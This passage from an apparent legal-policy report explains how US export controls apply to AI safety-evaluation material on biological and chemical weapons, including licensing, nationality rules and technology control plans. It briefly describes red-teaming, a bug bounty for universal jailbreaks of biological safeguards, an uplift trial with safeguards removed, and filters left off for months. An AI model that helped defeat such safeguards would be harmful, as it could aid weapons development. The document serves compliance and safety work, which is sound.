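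Another version of the argument is that a public model's answers are perhaps available to the public, since anyone can ask it the same question. Just Security rejects this because a response is individual content for one recipient, whereas publication requires wide distribution. The distinction is not perfect, since a library also hands over a book only when a reader requests it. But a model's answers vary, and the developer's filters are meant to withhold the hazardous ones. It would be strange to call an answer "generally accessible" when a professional red-teamer needed two days to extract it. The argument fails completely for an unreleased model, because the public cannot query it.

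The developer's better objection is the EAR's "required" test, which leaves general laboratory methods uncontrolled even when a model organizes them well. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed a similar test for the ITAR, which would have exempted information identical to what a manufacturer already uses to make a non-military product. A student writing a literature review also selects and organizes material, and it would be odd to treat every set of reading notes on a listed pathogen as a controlled document.

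The objection works well for summaries. It is weaker when the model adds information that nobody has published, such as a choice between conflicting published values, a step that the papers leave out, or a prediction that a technique from one organism will work in another.

To find such additions, a reviewer would start with the few passages that would be controlled if they were secret, and search the open literature for each one at the same level of detail. A paper that mentions a technique without giving the particular settings the model recommended does not show that those settings are published. The reviewer would also have to confirm that each source is open to everyone and, for ITAR material, that it appeared through one of the listed channels. Then she would compare the whole method with the sources to see whether any of them contains the same steps in the same order.

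This work is slow and may not produce a clear answer. Models sometimes invent references, so the reviewer cannot rely on the sources a model gives for a passage. Failing to find a source does not prove that none exists. Her notes would be valuable evidence if the government later questioned a release. They would also need protection, because a list that matches each step of a method to a public source is a guide to the method.

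### Does publishing an evaluation solve the problem?

Under the EAR, publishing material takes it outside the controls. Official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) confirmed that a researcher needed no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal's editors, unless an employer or sponsor had restricted its publication. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a researcher whose grant required the Department of Energy to clear a paper might break other laws by publishing without clearance, but this would not bring the paper under the EAR.

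The EAR may require a company to get a licence before it sends a transcript to one colleague from Brazil, yet allow it to publish the same transcript to the whole world without one. But no responsible developer would publish a working method for making a toxin just to avoid applying for a licence. It would publish the scores and remove the method, so the exclusion would not cover the part that needed it. Publication also does not excuse an earlier release. If the company sent the transcript to the colleague in March with no plan to publish, and then published it in June, the March release still needed a licence.

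The ITAR is harder because publishing may itself need authorisation. Foreign persons can read a public web page, so posting technical data on one can be an export. In 2015, the Department of State proposed explicitly requiring approval before technical data is made public. Approval could come from the Department, the Defense Department's Office of Security Review, a government contracting authority or another authorised official. Data published without approval would remain technical data, and anyone who passed it on knowing that it lacked approval would commit a violation.

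The Department maintained that these requirements "are not new". Export Law Blog called the position a Catch-22, since public information was exempt from the licensing rules but information could not become public without the government's permission. JD Supra reported that a Manhattan lawyer sued in October 2015, arguing that the rule restricted his freedom to discuss ITAR matters with clients and the public. A federal judge denied him a preliminary injunction in early 2016.

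The current definition of "public domain" does not include the proposed paragraph, and its paragraph (b) is marked "Reserved". This omission does not settle the matter, because the Department had described the proposed paragraph as a restatement of existing law. A developer that wants to publish anything close to technical data about a militarised agent would be wise to get approval first. Once the responsible agency has cleared data for unlimited distribution, the data is also exempt from licensing, even if nobody publishes it.

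### How the WMDP benchmark filtered its questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is an early example of a test whose developers had to deal with export rules before publishing it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. Most earlier tests of this kind were private, so outside researchers could not use them to study ways of removing dangerous knowledge from models.

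The team designed each question to cover knowledge that precedes, is closely related to or is a component of something dangerous, rather than the hazard itself. For part of the biology set, the team chose material that even a low-skilled person could find through routine online searches.

The team then filtered the questions, immediately dropping any that subject experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those fields. Finally, outside lawyers helped assess whether the publication complied with the ITAR and the EAR. The Center for AI Safety, the research organisation that led the project, stated in its announcement *The WMDP Benchmark* that the team "closely adhered to U.S. export control laws". It also mentioned a private set of the more hazardous questions that the experts had excluded.

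The law can treat those excluded questions differently from the ones meant for release. The authors included researchers at universities in India, Australia and Japan. While a question was meant for release, the EAR's rule on drafts would have let an American author send it to foreign co-authors. Once the team decided to withhold it, that rule no longer applied, and sharing any controlled information in it would have needed another legal basis.

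The proxy design also limited what the test could measure. Li and colleagues note that a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high-scoring one may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a plan. To measure whether a model can do this, testers have to ask it for a plan, and the answer is much closer to controlled information.

### The Dutch licence for the H5N1 paper

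A government has required an export licence for a scientific paper at least once. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread among ferrets, the usual animal model for human influenza. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached similar results. The US government had funded both projects.

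The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed the papers before they appeared. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, the board's decision, made public in December 2011, was that the journals should leave out the methods and give the details only to authorised researchers. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in the work, which lasted a year according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, the board supported full publication.

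Meanwhile the Dutch government had told Fouchier he needed an export licence to send his revised paper to *Science*, an American journal. The government relied on the European Union's 2009 regulation on dual-use items, which controlled the virus and the technology for producing it. Fouchier at first said he would publish without a licence, but he applied under protest in late April, and the government granted the licence within days. *Science* published the paper in June 2012.

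Erasmus continued to fight the requirement because it did not want to have to seek permission for future papers. It relied on two exclusions in the regulation. One covered information in the public domain, and Erasmus argued that the team had used published methods. The other covered "basic scientific research", which the regulation defined as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

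In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government on both points. It found that the paper contained more than public information, because the researchers had made their own choices in applying the known methods and had arrived at something new. It also found that the research had a practical aim, because the team wanted to learn whether the virus could become transmissible through the air. The court read the exclusions narrowly because the regulation's purpose was to prevent the spread of weapons.

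Erasmus appealed, and in July 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set the judgment aside on procedural grounds without deciding whether the paper had needed a licence. Fouchier had received his licence three years earlier.

The Haarlem court's reasoning is the closest to a judicial view on new information made from public methods, and it supports the argument that a combination can be controlled even when its parts are not. However, it has little weight as precedent, and the comparison with AI is imperfect. Fouchier's team reported new facts about a virus from its experiments, whereas a model that combines published steps produces a prediction that may be wrong.

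American law would probably have treated the paper differently. The EAR's definition of fundamental research depends on whether the researchers are free to publish, and research with a practical aim can still qualify. A university team that had accepted no restrictions could have relied on section 734.8. The American board could advise on publication but had no power to forbid it.

### Free speech limits on American controls

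The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that require people to get official permission before they speak. The Supreme Court held in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that a film censor must decide within a short, fixed time, that a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and that the government must go to court and prove its case if it wants to stop the film. Export licensing has never fit these requirements well.

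Daniel Bernstein sued in 1995 after the State Department told him that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption method he had devised as a graduate student at Berkeley. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one. It found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules, by then in the EAR, gave officials almost unlimited discretion without the *Freedman* safeguards. The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, the rehearing never took place, and the suit ended in 2003 without a ruling on the new rules.

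Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. In his case, the Sixth Circuit held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that code also makes computers do things, and the government may regulate this function if the regulation serves a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back to the trial judge because the export rules had changed, without deciding whether they were valid.

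The longest dispute began in 2013, when Defense Distributed, a Texas non-profit, posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol and the State Department told it to take them down because they might be ITAR technical data. The organisation sued in 2015. The Fifth Circuit refused a preliminary injunction in September 2016, reasoning that the public interest in national security outweighed a temporary loss of speech. The majority did not decide whether the rule was constitutional, but the dissenting judge called it a prior restraint.

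In 2018 the government agreed in a settlement to allow publication, but several states sued and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the arrangement. In 2020 the government moved many firearms from the ITAR to the EAR and wrote the clause that keeps machine-ready gun files controlled even when they are online. The states challenged this too, but in April 2021 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision.

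None of these cases produced a final ruling on whether the government may require a licence to publish technical information. But they suggest that a human evaluator's written report, which tells people about a risk, has a stronger claim to protection than a file that a machine can execute. They also concern publication, and most test material is never published. The government's position is stronger for private transfers. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit rejected a First Amendment challenge by Chi Mak, an engineer convicted of trying to send naval technical data to China.

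Scholars disagree about how far the older cases apply to AI. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects model outputs, because Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source and because developers make editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* counters that it is a mistake to see an output as a message from one human to another, though it accepts that some AI laws could be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still regard restrictions on a model's open release, or on user access to it, as an administrative prior restraint.

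Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that nobody knows whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. The same approach would suit evaluation reports, which have a stronger claim to be speech. Under *Freedman*, a licensing system for publishing them would need a firm deadline, narrow criteria and prompt court review, with the burden of proof on the government. Court review would be the largest change, given the limits on legal challenges that FedEx faced.

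## When does sharing test material with a foreign colleague need a licence?

Most test material goes to a few colleagues and is never published, so the exclusions for published information seldom apply. Once a compliance officer finds controlled information in a file, she has to work out what the recipient would see, which country the law treats as the destination, and whether that kind of information needs a licence to go there.

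### Possible access and actual access

Suppose the tester saves a controlled transcript in a shared folder that forty employees, including six foreign persons, can open. Saving it there is not a release, but a release occurs if any of the six opens the file, even by mistake. Under the State Department's 2016 definition, an inspection is a release only if it "reveals technical data to a foreign person". The department wrote this definition partly to bring the ITAR closer to the EAR.

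Sharing test material needs a licence only if the foreign colleague sees the controlled part. A colleague who attends a meeting about the scores receives nothing controlled if the transcript stays closed. Someone who glimpses a page of dense text on another person's screen has probably not learned enough for a licence to be needed either, though an officer would be unwise to rely on that if the page stayed up for ten minutes.

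A folder that unauthorised foreign persons can open is a risk even if none of them has opened it. The company may have to show years later that no foreign person read the file, which is difficult unless its system logged every visit. Under the ITAR, a company also needs authorisation to give a foreign person a password or decryption key that "can cause or enable" access to unencrypted technical data, so handing over the password can be a violation even if the recipient never uses it. If the shared folder is encrypted and an employee's ordinary login opens it, the login arguably counts as such a key. The EAR's equivalent rule is narrower, requiring authorisation only if the sender knows that passing on the key would result in a release.

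### Encrypted storage and transfer

A company can store or send controlled files abroad without exporting them if it encrypts them properly. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019) added this rule to the ITAR, and the EAR has a similar one. The current text is in the eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*. The ITAR conditions are:

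- the data is unclassified
- end-to-end encryption protects it
- the encryption meets a US federal standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successor, or is at least comparable in strength to a widely used cipher, AES-128
- nobody intentionally sends the data to a person in a country on the ITAR's list of proscribed countries, or stores it there
- nobody sends it from such a country

The version in BIS's EAR bars intentionally storing data in Russia or in a listed group of countries. Under both regimes, data that only passes through a country over the internet does not count as stored there.

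End-to-end encryption is the hardest condition to meet. The data must stay encrypted from the sender, or the sender's security boundary within the country, to the recipient, and no third party may have the means to decrypt it. Many ordinary cloud and chat services hold the keys so that they can search files or display them in a browser, and a transcript on such a service does not meet the condition. Storing it there is still not an export if the servers are in the United States and no foreign person reads the file. An export can occur if the provider copies the file to a data centre abroad or lets its foreign engineers work on decrypted files.

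The rule covers only storage and transit. Under the ITAR, the intended recipient must be the sender, a US person in the United States, or someone authorised to receive the data. A British systems administrator may look after the encrypted files, because the ability to access data in encrypted form does not count as a release, but he is not allowed to have the key.

American staff may also need a licence when they travel abroad. Under the ITAR, using a password to decrypt technical data outside the United States is a release, even if nobody else is present. A tester in a London hotel therefore needs a licence or an exemption before reading a transcript about a militarised agent.

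### Which nationality counts?

The EAR and the ITAR can treat a release to the same foreign person inside the United States as an export to different countries. BIS's definition in the EAR treats it as an export to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". The State Department's definition in the ITAR, which still stood in September 2026, treats it as an export to every country in which the person "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency".

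The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the example of a Haitian citizen who later becomes a Canadian citizen. Under the EAR she is Canadian. Under the ITAR she is both Canadian and Haitian, and giving up her Haitian citizenship would not change that. The ITAR counts permanent residency, however, only if the person still holds it.

The State Department (2022) proposed dropping former citizenships from the definition because its experience with the rule had persuaded it that the test did not need them. Under that proposal, the woman in the example would have counted as only Canadian once she had renounced her Haitian citizenship. The Department has not adopted the change, so a scientist who left an embargoed country as a child and gave up its citizenship still counts as a national of that country whenever somebody shows her technical data.

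The EAR's rule is simpler, but it does not always favour the employee. It treats an Iranian who has since become a British citizen as British, but it treats a British citizen who has since become a permanent resident of Singapore as Singaporean, and Singapore is not in the Australia Group.

Sending a file abroad is an export to the country that receives it, but the nationality of the people who see it there also matters. If a British institute shows American technical data to a Brazilian employee in London, the ITAR treats this as a "reexport" to Brazil and to any other country whose citizenship she has held. The EAR has a similar concept. A 2016 State Department rule combined the ITAR's provisions on foreign employers' dual-national and third-country staff into one exemption, so the institute would check whether it applies before asking for a separate approval.

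### When does the EAR require a licence?

The Commerce Control List gives each entry one or more reasons for control, and the Commerce Country Chart shows which of those reasons require a licence for each country. The chart divides the chemical and biological weapons reason, "CB", into columns, which BIS's *Control Policy* explains.

Most of the biological technology an evaluation might produce falls under CB Column 2, which requires a licence for every destination except Australia Group members. The column covers technology for producing or disposing of the listed pathogens, nearly all the listed toxins, and the chemical precursors. It also covers technology for developing, producing or using certain laboratory and production equipment, so the same country rule applies to a transcript on how to run a controlled piece of equipment as to one on growing a listed bacterium.

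The Australia Group has 43 members, including most Western allies. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, a conversation with a Canadian in a Manhattan office is legally an export, but it would need no licence if it concerned a CB Column 2 pathogen, because Canada is a member. They suggest that this route may be enough for developers whose foreign staff come mainly from member countries, and they discuss the compliance options at greater length in a white paper for the Law Reform Institute.

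Australia Group membership does not match military alliances. India joined in January 2018, so an Indian microbiologist can receive CB Column 2 technology on the same terms as a British one. Brazil, Israel and Singapore are not members, so sharing it with their nationals requires a licence.

CB Column 1 is much stricter and requires a licence for all destinations, expressly including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. It covers two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, along with their genetic elements and the technology for producing or disposing of them. Both toxins are also in the strictest schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which probably explains the stricter rule.

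This exception is easy to miss, and ricin is a likely subject for tests. If a Canadian employee writes prompts about ricin and an American colleague then shows him non-public production know-how from the results, the company needs a licence despite the Australia Group rule. A team that relies on its members' nationalities to avoid needing a licence should therefore keep files on these two toxins separate from its other files.

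For dual-use items of nuclear significance, BIS requires a licence under NP Column 1 for all destinations except members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India is not a member, so sharing a CBRN report with the same Indian contractor might require a licence for an annex on nuclear equipment but not for the biological part.

### Work with foreign governments

If the chart shows that a licence is required, the exporter can check whether a licence exception applies, the most relevant being License Exception GOV. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, it permits exports of controlled technology to a foreign ministry or agency, or an international organisation, that is working with the United States or an allied government on counterproliferation or biodefence. The recipient must use the technology only for official, non-commercial purposes.

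The GOV exception usually adds little for a British testing institute, which can already receive CB Column 2 technology without a licence under the country chart. It matters more for an agency outside the Australia Group, or for a file on one of the two CB Column 1 toxins if the exception's other conditions allow it. An AI testing programme would have to be part of counterproliferation or biodefence work to qualify, even if a government runs it, and a developer would want the agency to confirm this in writing. If the institute hired a private consultancy to read the transcripts, the developer would also have to check whether the exception covered the consultancy.

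### Known weapons uses

Under the EAR, a "catch-all" rule can require a licence even for material that needs none under the country chart or that no control list names. Sections 744.2 to 744.4 prohibit exporting any item without a licence if the exporter knows that someone will use it, directly or indirectly, for certain nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons purposes. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and an exporter who deliberately avoids learning the facts counts as knowing them. The rule could cover a transcript about a new chemical or biological agent that no control list names.

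The rule should seldom affect an ordinary evaluation, because a red-teamer who wants to make a model safer is not building a weapon. It would matter if something about the recipient looked suspicious, for example if a contractor pressed for working steps that the test does not need or refused to say who else will read the report. The company would then have to resolve its suspicions before sending anything. BIS can also tell a company that a particular export could involve a weapons use, and the company then needs a licence for it.

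A companion rule in section 744.6 forbids "U.S. persons" to support weapons programmes anywhere in the world, even if they send nothing. For this rule, the term includes anybody in the United States. A Canadian employee in San Francisco therefore counts as a US person when he helps somebody with a project, even though he is a foreign person when a colleague shows him a transcript. CSET notes that the rule applies even to support based entirely on published information, so the exclusion for public material offers no protection.

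Bloomfield and colleagues worry that the wording is broad enough to trouble honest testers. It covers any service that a person knows "may assist or benefit" the design or production of biological weapons, which might seem to include getting a model to describe such a design. They argue that such testing is not covered, because testing a model is a different activity from developing a weapon. This is the better reading, since evaluations are not normally connected to a weapons programme. But they point out that BIS has issued no explicit guidance on the question.

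The two articles differ on purely domestic work. According to CSET, export controls do not or could not cover activities that take place entirely within the United States and involve no foreign person. Bloomfield and colleagues say the rule on assistance applies in the United States as well as abroad. On their reading, limiting a test to American staff would remove the deemed export problem but not the one raised by the assistance rule.

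CSET also argues that the rule raises no prior restraint problem under the First Amendment, because it controls activities rather than information. That distinction is clear when the activity is building equipment for a weapons laboratory, but less convincing when the only activity is explaining something to another person.

### Why does the ITAR almost always require permission?

The ITAR has no country chart that frees friendly destinations from licensing, so an exporter must apply to DDTC unless an exemption covers the export. The State Department's licensing rules treat meetings, telephone calls and emails the same way. A British colleague who can read a transcript about a natural pathogen without a licence still needs permission to hear a description of how a model proposed to militarise it.

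Licence exemptions cover a great deal of US defence trade with Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia. The State Department introduced the newest exemption, for the United Kingdom and Australia, in August 2024 and finalised it in December 2025. It applies only between "Authorized Users" located in those two countries and the United States, according to PRIA's *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions*, an automated summary of the rule. An Excluded Technology List removes some items from the exemption, and the State Department estimated that about 18 per cent of licence requests for the United Kingdom and Australia would fall outside it for that reason.

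Bloomfield and colleagues report that the exemptions for all three allies exclude controlled information about biological agents. This is probably because the exemptions exist to speed up joint defence production, such as the AUKUS project to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and governments prefer to review the most dangerous technologies case by case. All four countries have renounced biological weapons by treaty, so their defence industries have no joint programme to make them and the exclusion does not hinder their work. Safety testing is unusual in giving allies a peaceful reason to exchange such information.

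The exemption for full-time foreign employees of American universities may help an academic partner. It does nothing for a company's own staff.

An American who helps a foreign person with a weapon may need approval for the help itself, even if every fact involved is public. The ITAR treats performing a "defence service" for a foreign person as an export, whether it happens in the United States or abroad. CSET gives the example of someone who uses an AI system to help a foreign person develop a better weapon, which it says needs authorisation even if the AI technology itself is uncontrolled. An evaluator who explains to a British colleague why a model's answer is dangerous is not helping him to build anything, but correcting the design with him step by step would be harder to defend.

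### Types of licence

A deemed export licence from BIS lets an employer show specified EAR technology to a foreign person in the United States. BIS considers chemical and biological applications case by case and refuses a licence if the export would make "a material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons. It considers, for instance:

- the stated use, and whether it is appropriate
- how much the information could contribute to a weapon
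- the record of the destination country on weapons proliferation, and the quality of its own export controls
- the risk that somebody will divert the information
- whether the recipient can store it securely
- any assurances that the recipient or its government has given

A developer with a defensive purpose, a named recipient and a secure place to read the files should have a reasonable case for a licence. The outcome also depends on the recipient's nationality. For Chinese nationals, BIS adds a review under its national security policy, and for Russian and Belarusian nationals, its general policy is to refuse.

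ITAR permission takes more preparation because anyone in the business of exporting defence articles or furnishing defence services must first register with DDTC. Under the State Department's rules, doing so on a single occasion counts as being in business, so a software company may have to register before it can show one file to a Canadian employee.

After registering, the company can apply for a licence or for a technical assistance agreement, which is a contract, approved by DDTC, under which an American party discloses technical data to a foreign one or performs defence services for it. A licence suits a disclosure whose contents the company can describe in advance, while an agreement suits a project in which the company and a foreign institute expect to exchange prompts, results and advice over several rounds of testing.

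A testing team can seldom describe its results in advance, because the test is meant to find out what the model will produce. Its licence application would probably have to define categories of information, such as transcripts about certain classes of agent, and exclude anything else. If the model then produced something outside those categories, the company would have to withhold that part until it had the licence amended.

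Both agencies can approve repeated transfers over several years, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. Such an authorisation names the foreign parties and saves the company from applying for each disclosure. It would suit a standing team of evaluators, but would not help if a developer discovered halfway through a test that it needed a specialist not named in the authorisation.

If a file falls under both regimes, a State Department licence or agreement may also authorise the export of the items subject to the EAR, in which case the exporter needs no separate approval from Commerce. A transcript with instructions for both growing and militarising a listed bacterium could therefore go to a foreign evaluator under one approval. An ITAR exemption, by contrast, can cover EAR items only if they are for use in or with a defence article and are sent in the same shipment.

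### How long does permission take?

Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that a first authorisation from either agency takes "a month or more", while developers try to finish their evaluations within weeks. *Defense Trade with UK and Australia Liberalized*, a note by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that DDTC must decide applications for Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada within 30 to 45 days "where practicable" if no exemption covers the export. This State Department target should apply to exports of biological technical data to a British institute, but it is less clear that it applies to a British employee in California, whose employer is not sending anything to Britain. The target also excludes the time the company takes to register and prepare the application.

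A company that does not know whether the ITAR covers a file can ask DDTC for a "commodity jurisdiction" determination without registering first. DDTC promises a preliminary response within 10 working days of receiving a complete request, and after 45 days without a final answer the applicant may ask for faster treatment. If the ITAR applies, the company still has to obtain a licence, so the determination and the licence together can take three months.

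### Changes to the ITAR in late 2026

The State Department has been loosening the ITAR, but none of the changes in force by early December 2026 removes the need for permission to share biological technical data. In October it proposed a wide review of the Munitions List and the related definitions and exemptions, with comments due by 30 November. PRIA says the aim is to concentrate on the most sensitive items, remove others from the list and add new ways to export without a licence. The existing text applies until the Department issues a final rule. Militarised pathogens are among the most sensitive items on the list, so they are unlikely to be removed.

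A separate plan would create a general licence for close partners. Brunnstrom (2026), in *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners*, reported on 3 December that the Department hoped to act "in the next month or so". Fleet White, the assistant secretary responsible, described the licence as advance approval for transfers of certain defence articles. He said it could permit licence-free transfers of some lower-risk items to countries such as South Korea. Information about biological weapons is very unlikely to count as lower-risk. A general licence for safety testing would be useful to developers, but White did not mention one.

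Changes to the embargo list affect some individuals more immediately. According to Berkeley Lab's export control office, DDTC generally refuses licences for the proscribed countries. Under the ITAR, a person's former citizenships also count. Hadawe (2026), in *US revises defense trade policy toward Syria, ending blanket denial policy*, reported on 1 October that the United States had taken Syria off the list of countries subject to comprehensive denial. The law firm Crowell & Moring reported Cambodia's removal from the list of proscribed countries in November 2025. A British evaluator who was born in Syria still needs a licence to see technical data, but her employer's application is no longer almost certain to be refused on that ground.

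### Five recipients

The table applies these rules to the five pieces of test material classified earlier. It assumes that the know-how in C concerns a CB Column 2 pathogen and that nobody knows of a weapons use. The sender is an American in San Francisco. The UK evaluator works at a government institute in London, and the other four recipients are in the United States. The Canadian, the Indian and the dual national are there on work visas. The Canadian, the Indian and the institute's staff have never held another citizenship or permanent residency. The dual national was born an Iranian citizen and later became a British one.

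| Recipient | A: scores; B: questions from published papers; E: safeguard report without hazardous content | C: non-public production know-how for a listed pathogen | D: information on militarily modified agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian employee | Not a controlled export, so no licence | Deemed export to Canada. No licence under EAR CB Column 2 | Deemed export to Canada. ITAR licence needed, because the Canadian exemption leaves it out |
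| UK government evaluator | Not a controlled export, so no licence | Export to the UK. No licence under EAR CB Column 2 | Export to the UK. ITAR licence or technical assistance agreement needed, because the UK exemption leaves it out |
| Indian contractor | Not a controlled export, so no licence | Deemed export to India. No licence under EAR CB Column 2, because India is in the Australia Group | Deemed export to India. ITAR licence needed |
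| Chinese citizen with US permanent residency | Not a controlled export, so no licence | Not an export, because the deemed export rule does not apply to green card holders | Not an export, because he is a US person in the United States |
| Iranian and British dual national | Not a controlled export, so no licence | Deemed export to the UK only. No licence under EAR CB Column 2 | Deemed export to both the UK and Iran. ITAR licence needed, and DDTC would probably refuse it |

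Sharing A, B or E needs no licence, whoever the recipient is, because the regulations do not cover the material. The Bureau of Industry and Security states that information outside its definition of "technology" is not subject to the EAR. The result for B is a little less certain under the ITAR if the source paper appeared only on a website, and the result for E changes completely if someone attaches the model's answer.

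The Chinese citizen has the widest access of the five because his green card takes him outside the deemed export rule, as the BIS guidance confirms. But if the tester emails him the transcript while he is visiting his parents in Shanghai, that is an ordinary export to China, which needs a licence for C as well as D. If he collects the file on behalf of a foreign company, the company is also a recipient, and it is a foreign person.

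If the know-how in C concerned ricin, four of the five rows would change. The Canadian, the UK institute, the Indian and the dual national would all come under CB Column 1, and the sender would need a BIS licence or an available exception for each. The sender would also face a licence requirement for C if the contractor were Brazilian instead of Indian, even for an ordinary listed pathogen.

An employee may also need a licence to take his own writing abroad. The EAR covers all items in the United States, whatever the author's nationality. If the Canadian writes a controlled protocol himself in San Francisco, nobody has released it to him. But if he takes it on a work trip to Brazil, he is exporting it and needs a licence.

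The London institute may also want to quote the American material in a report for another government. Under the EAR, foreign technology that incorporates controlled American technology can fall outside the regulations if the American part makes up no more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for the most heavily restricted destinations. The institute would have to file a one-time report with BIS before relying on this rule, and it would struggle to value three paragraphs of a transcript. The ITAR has no such threshold. Technical data remains under the ITAR when it is incorporated into another item, so if the report included even one controlled paragraph from D, the institute would need American approval before passing on that part of the report.

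## How do developers and evaluators comply in practice?

Developers have published little about how they apply export controls to their own tests. Their documents show that they limit who sees evaluation material, but the reasons they give are mostly to prevent misuse or protect trade secrets. The detailed advice on export compliance comes from lawyers outside the companies.

### What developers disclose

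Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, lists export control regulations among the possible reasons for redacting the company's Risk Reports. These reasons apply to the version for ordinary employees as well as the public one, so Anthropic allows that export law may limit what its own staff can read.

Under Anthropic's policy, at least 200 employees receive the full report, and all "regular-clearance" staff receive a minimally redacted version. The policy's rules on redaction and distribution do not mention nationality. If a full report contained ITAR technical data, Anthropic would need permission to share it with each foreign person among the recipients. Outside reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights, so a foreign reviewer might see less than an American one.

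Anthropic gave other reasons for its earlier redactions. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), on protections against CBRN misuse, explains that the company withheld proprietary information, details that could help attackers and unfinished analyses. For a pilot report on the risk of misaligned behaviour by its models, Anthropic (2025) showed all the redacted text to its technical employees and to METR, an independent evaluator.

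OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) offers outside researchers $50,000 for a "universal" jailbreak that defeats the company's biological safeguards in a set challenge. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcement mentions neither nationality nor export control, though OpenAI may raise them in the application form or the agreement. In an earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the agreement covered all prompts, completions and findings. This secrecy helps stop a working jailbreak from spreading, but it also means the findings do not count as "published" under the EAR.

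Outsiders cannot always tell whether foreign organisations took part in a test. One developer declined to identify the organisations it worked with on evaluations in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In the same survey, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

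### A technology control plan for an evaluation team

A technology control plan is a written plan for keeping an organisation's controlled information from unauthorised people. Universities, national laboratories and defence contractors already use such plans. Just Security recommends that AI developers adopt plans that include personnel screening, digital and physical security, logs of internal model use, training and audits. The steps below apply that advice, and the rules on classification and licensing, to a capability evaluation.

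Before a test, the compliance officer sorts the questions, answer keys and planned prompts by the export rules that cover them. She cannot classify outputs that do not exist yet, so she gives each test a provisional label based on the most sensitive answer it is likely to produce. A test about growing a listed bacterium would be provisionally labelled EAR technology, and one about militarised agents ITAR technical data. Tests about ricin would get their own label because that toxin has a stricter licence rule.

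The officer screens staff and contractors by recording each participant's citizenship and permanent residency, as well as any former citizenships if the test may produce ITAR material. She also needs to know which people each contractor will assign, because an American consultancy may employ a Brazilian analyst. One test can involve several outside firms. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use a version of Claude whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. Two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants, and Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic would have had to obtain nationality information from all three firms to know who could receive controlled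 material.

Teams store controlled files separately, with an encrypted folder, a list of named users and an access log for each category. They also need a room where foreign colleagues cannot see the screens or overhear the discussion.

A log of model use records who queried the model, which version they used, and what it answered. If a foreign employee unexpectedly receives controlled information, the company can then find out what the employee saw. Because the log will also contain that information, the engineers who maintain it need the same authorisation as the testers.

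Events are hard to reconstruct without such a log, as a case at Anthropic shows. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that its biological filters had not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the recording of suspicious conversations. Around 50,000 people had access to the platforms. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without checks that could have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about.

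Anthropic had a model search every message that people sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. An export control review would have needed different priorities, because red-teaming transcripts are reassuring to someone looking for misuse but are also the most likely to contain controlled information. The reviewer would also have needed to know the nationality of everyone who read them.

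Before a transcript circulates, a biologist checks it for specific, non-public know-how, and the compliance officer decides which rules apply to it. Both should be US persons if the transcript may contain ITAR technical data. Just Security estimates that classifying information typically takes hours of expert work. At two hours each, 500 transcripts would take one reviewer about six months. A developer could use a model to choose which transcripts people read first, as Anthropic did, but Just Security warns that automated systems cannot reliably make the legal decision.

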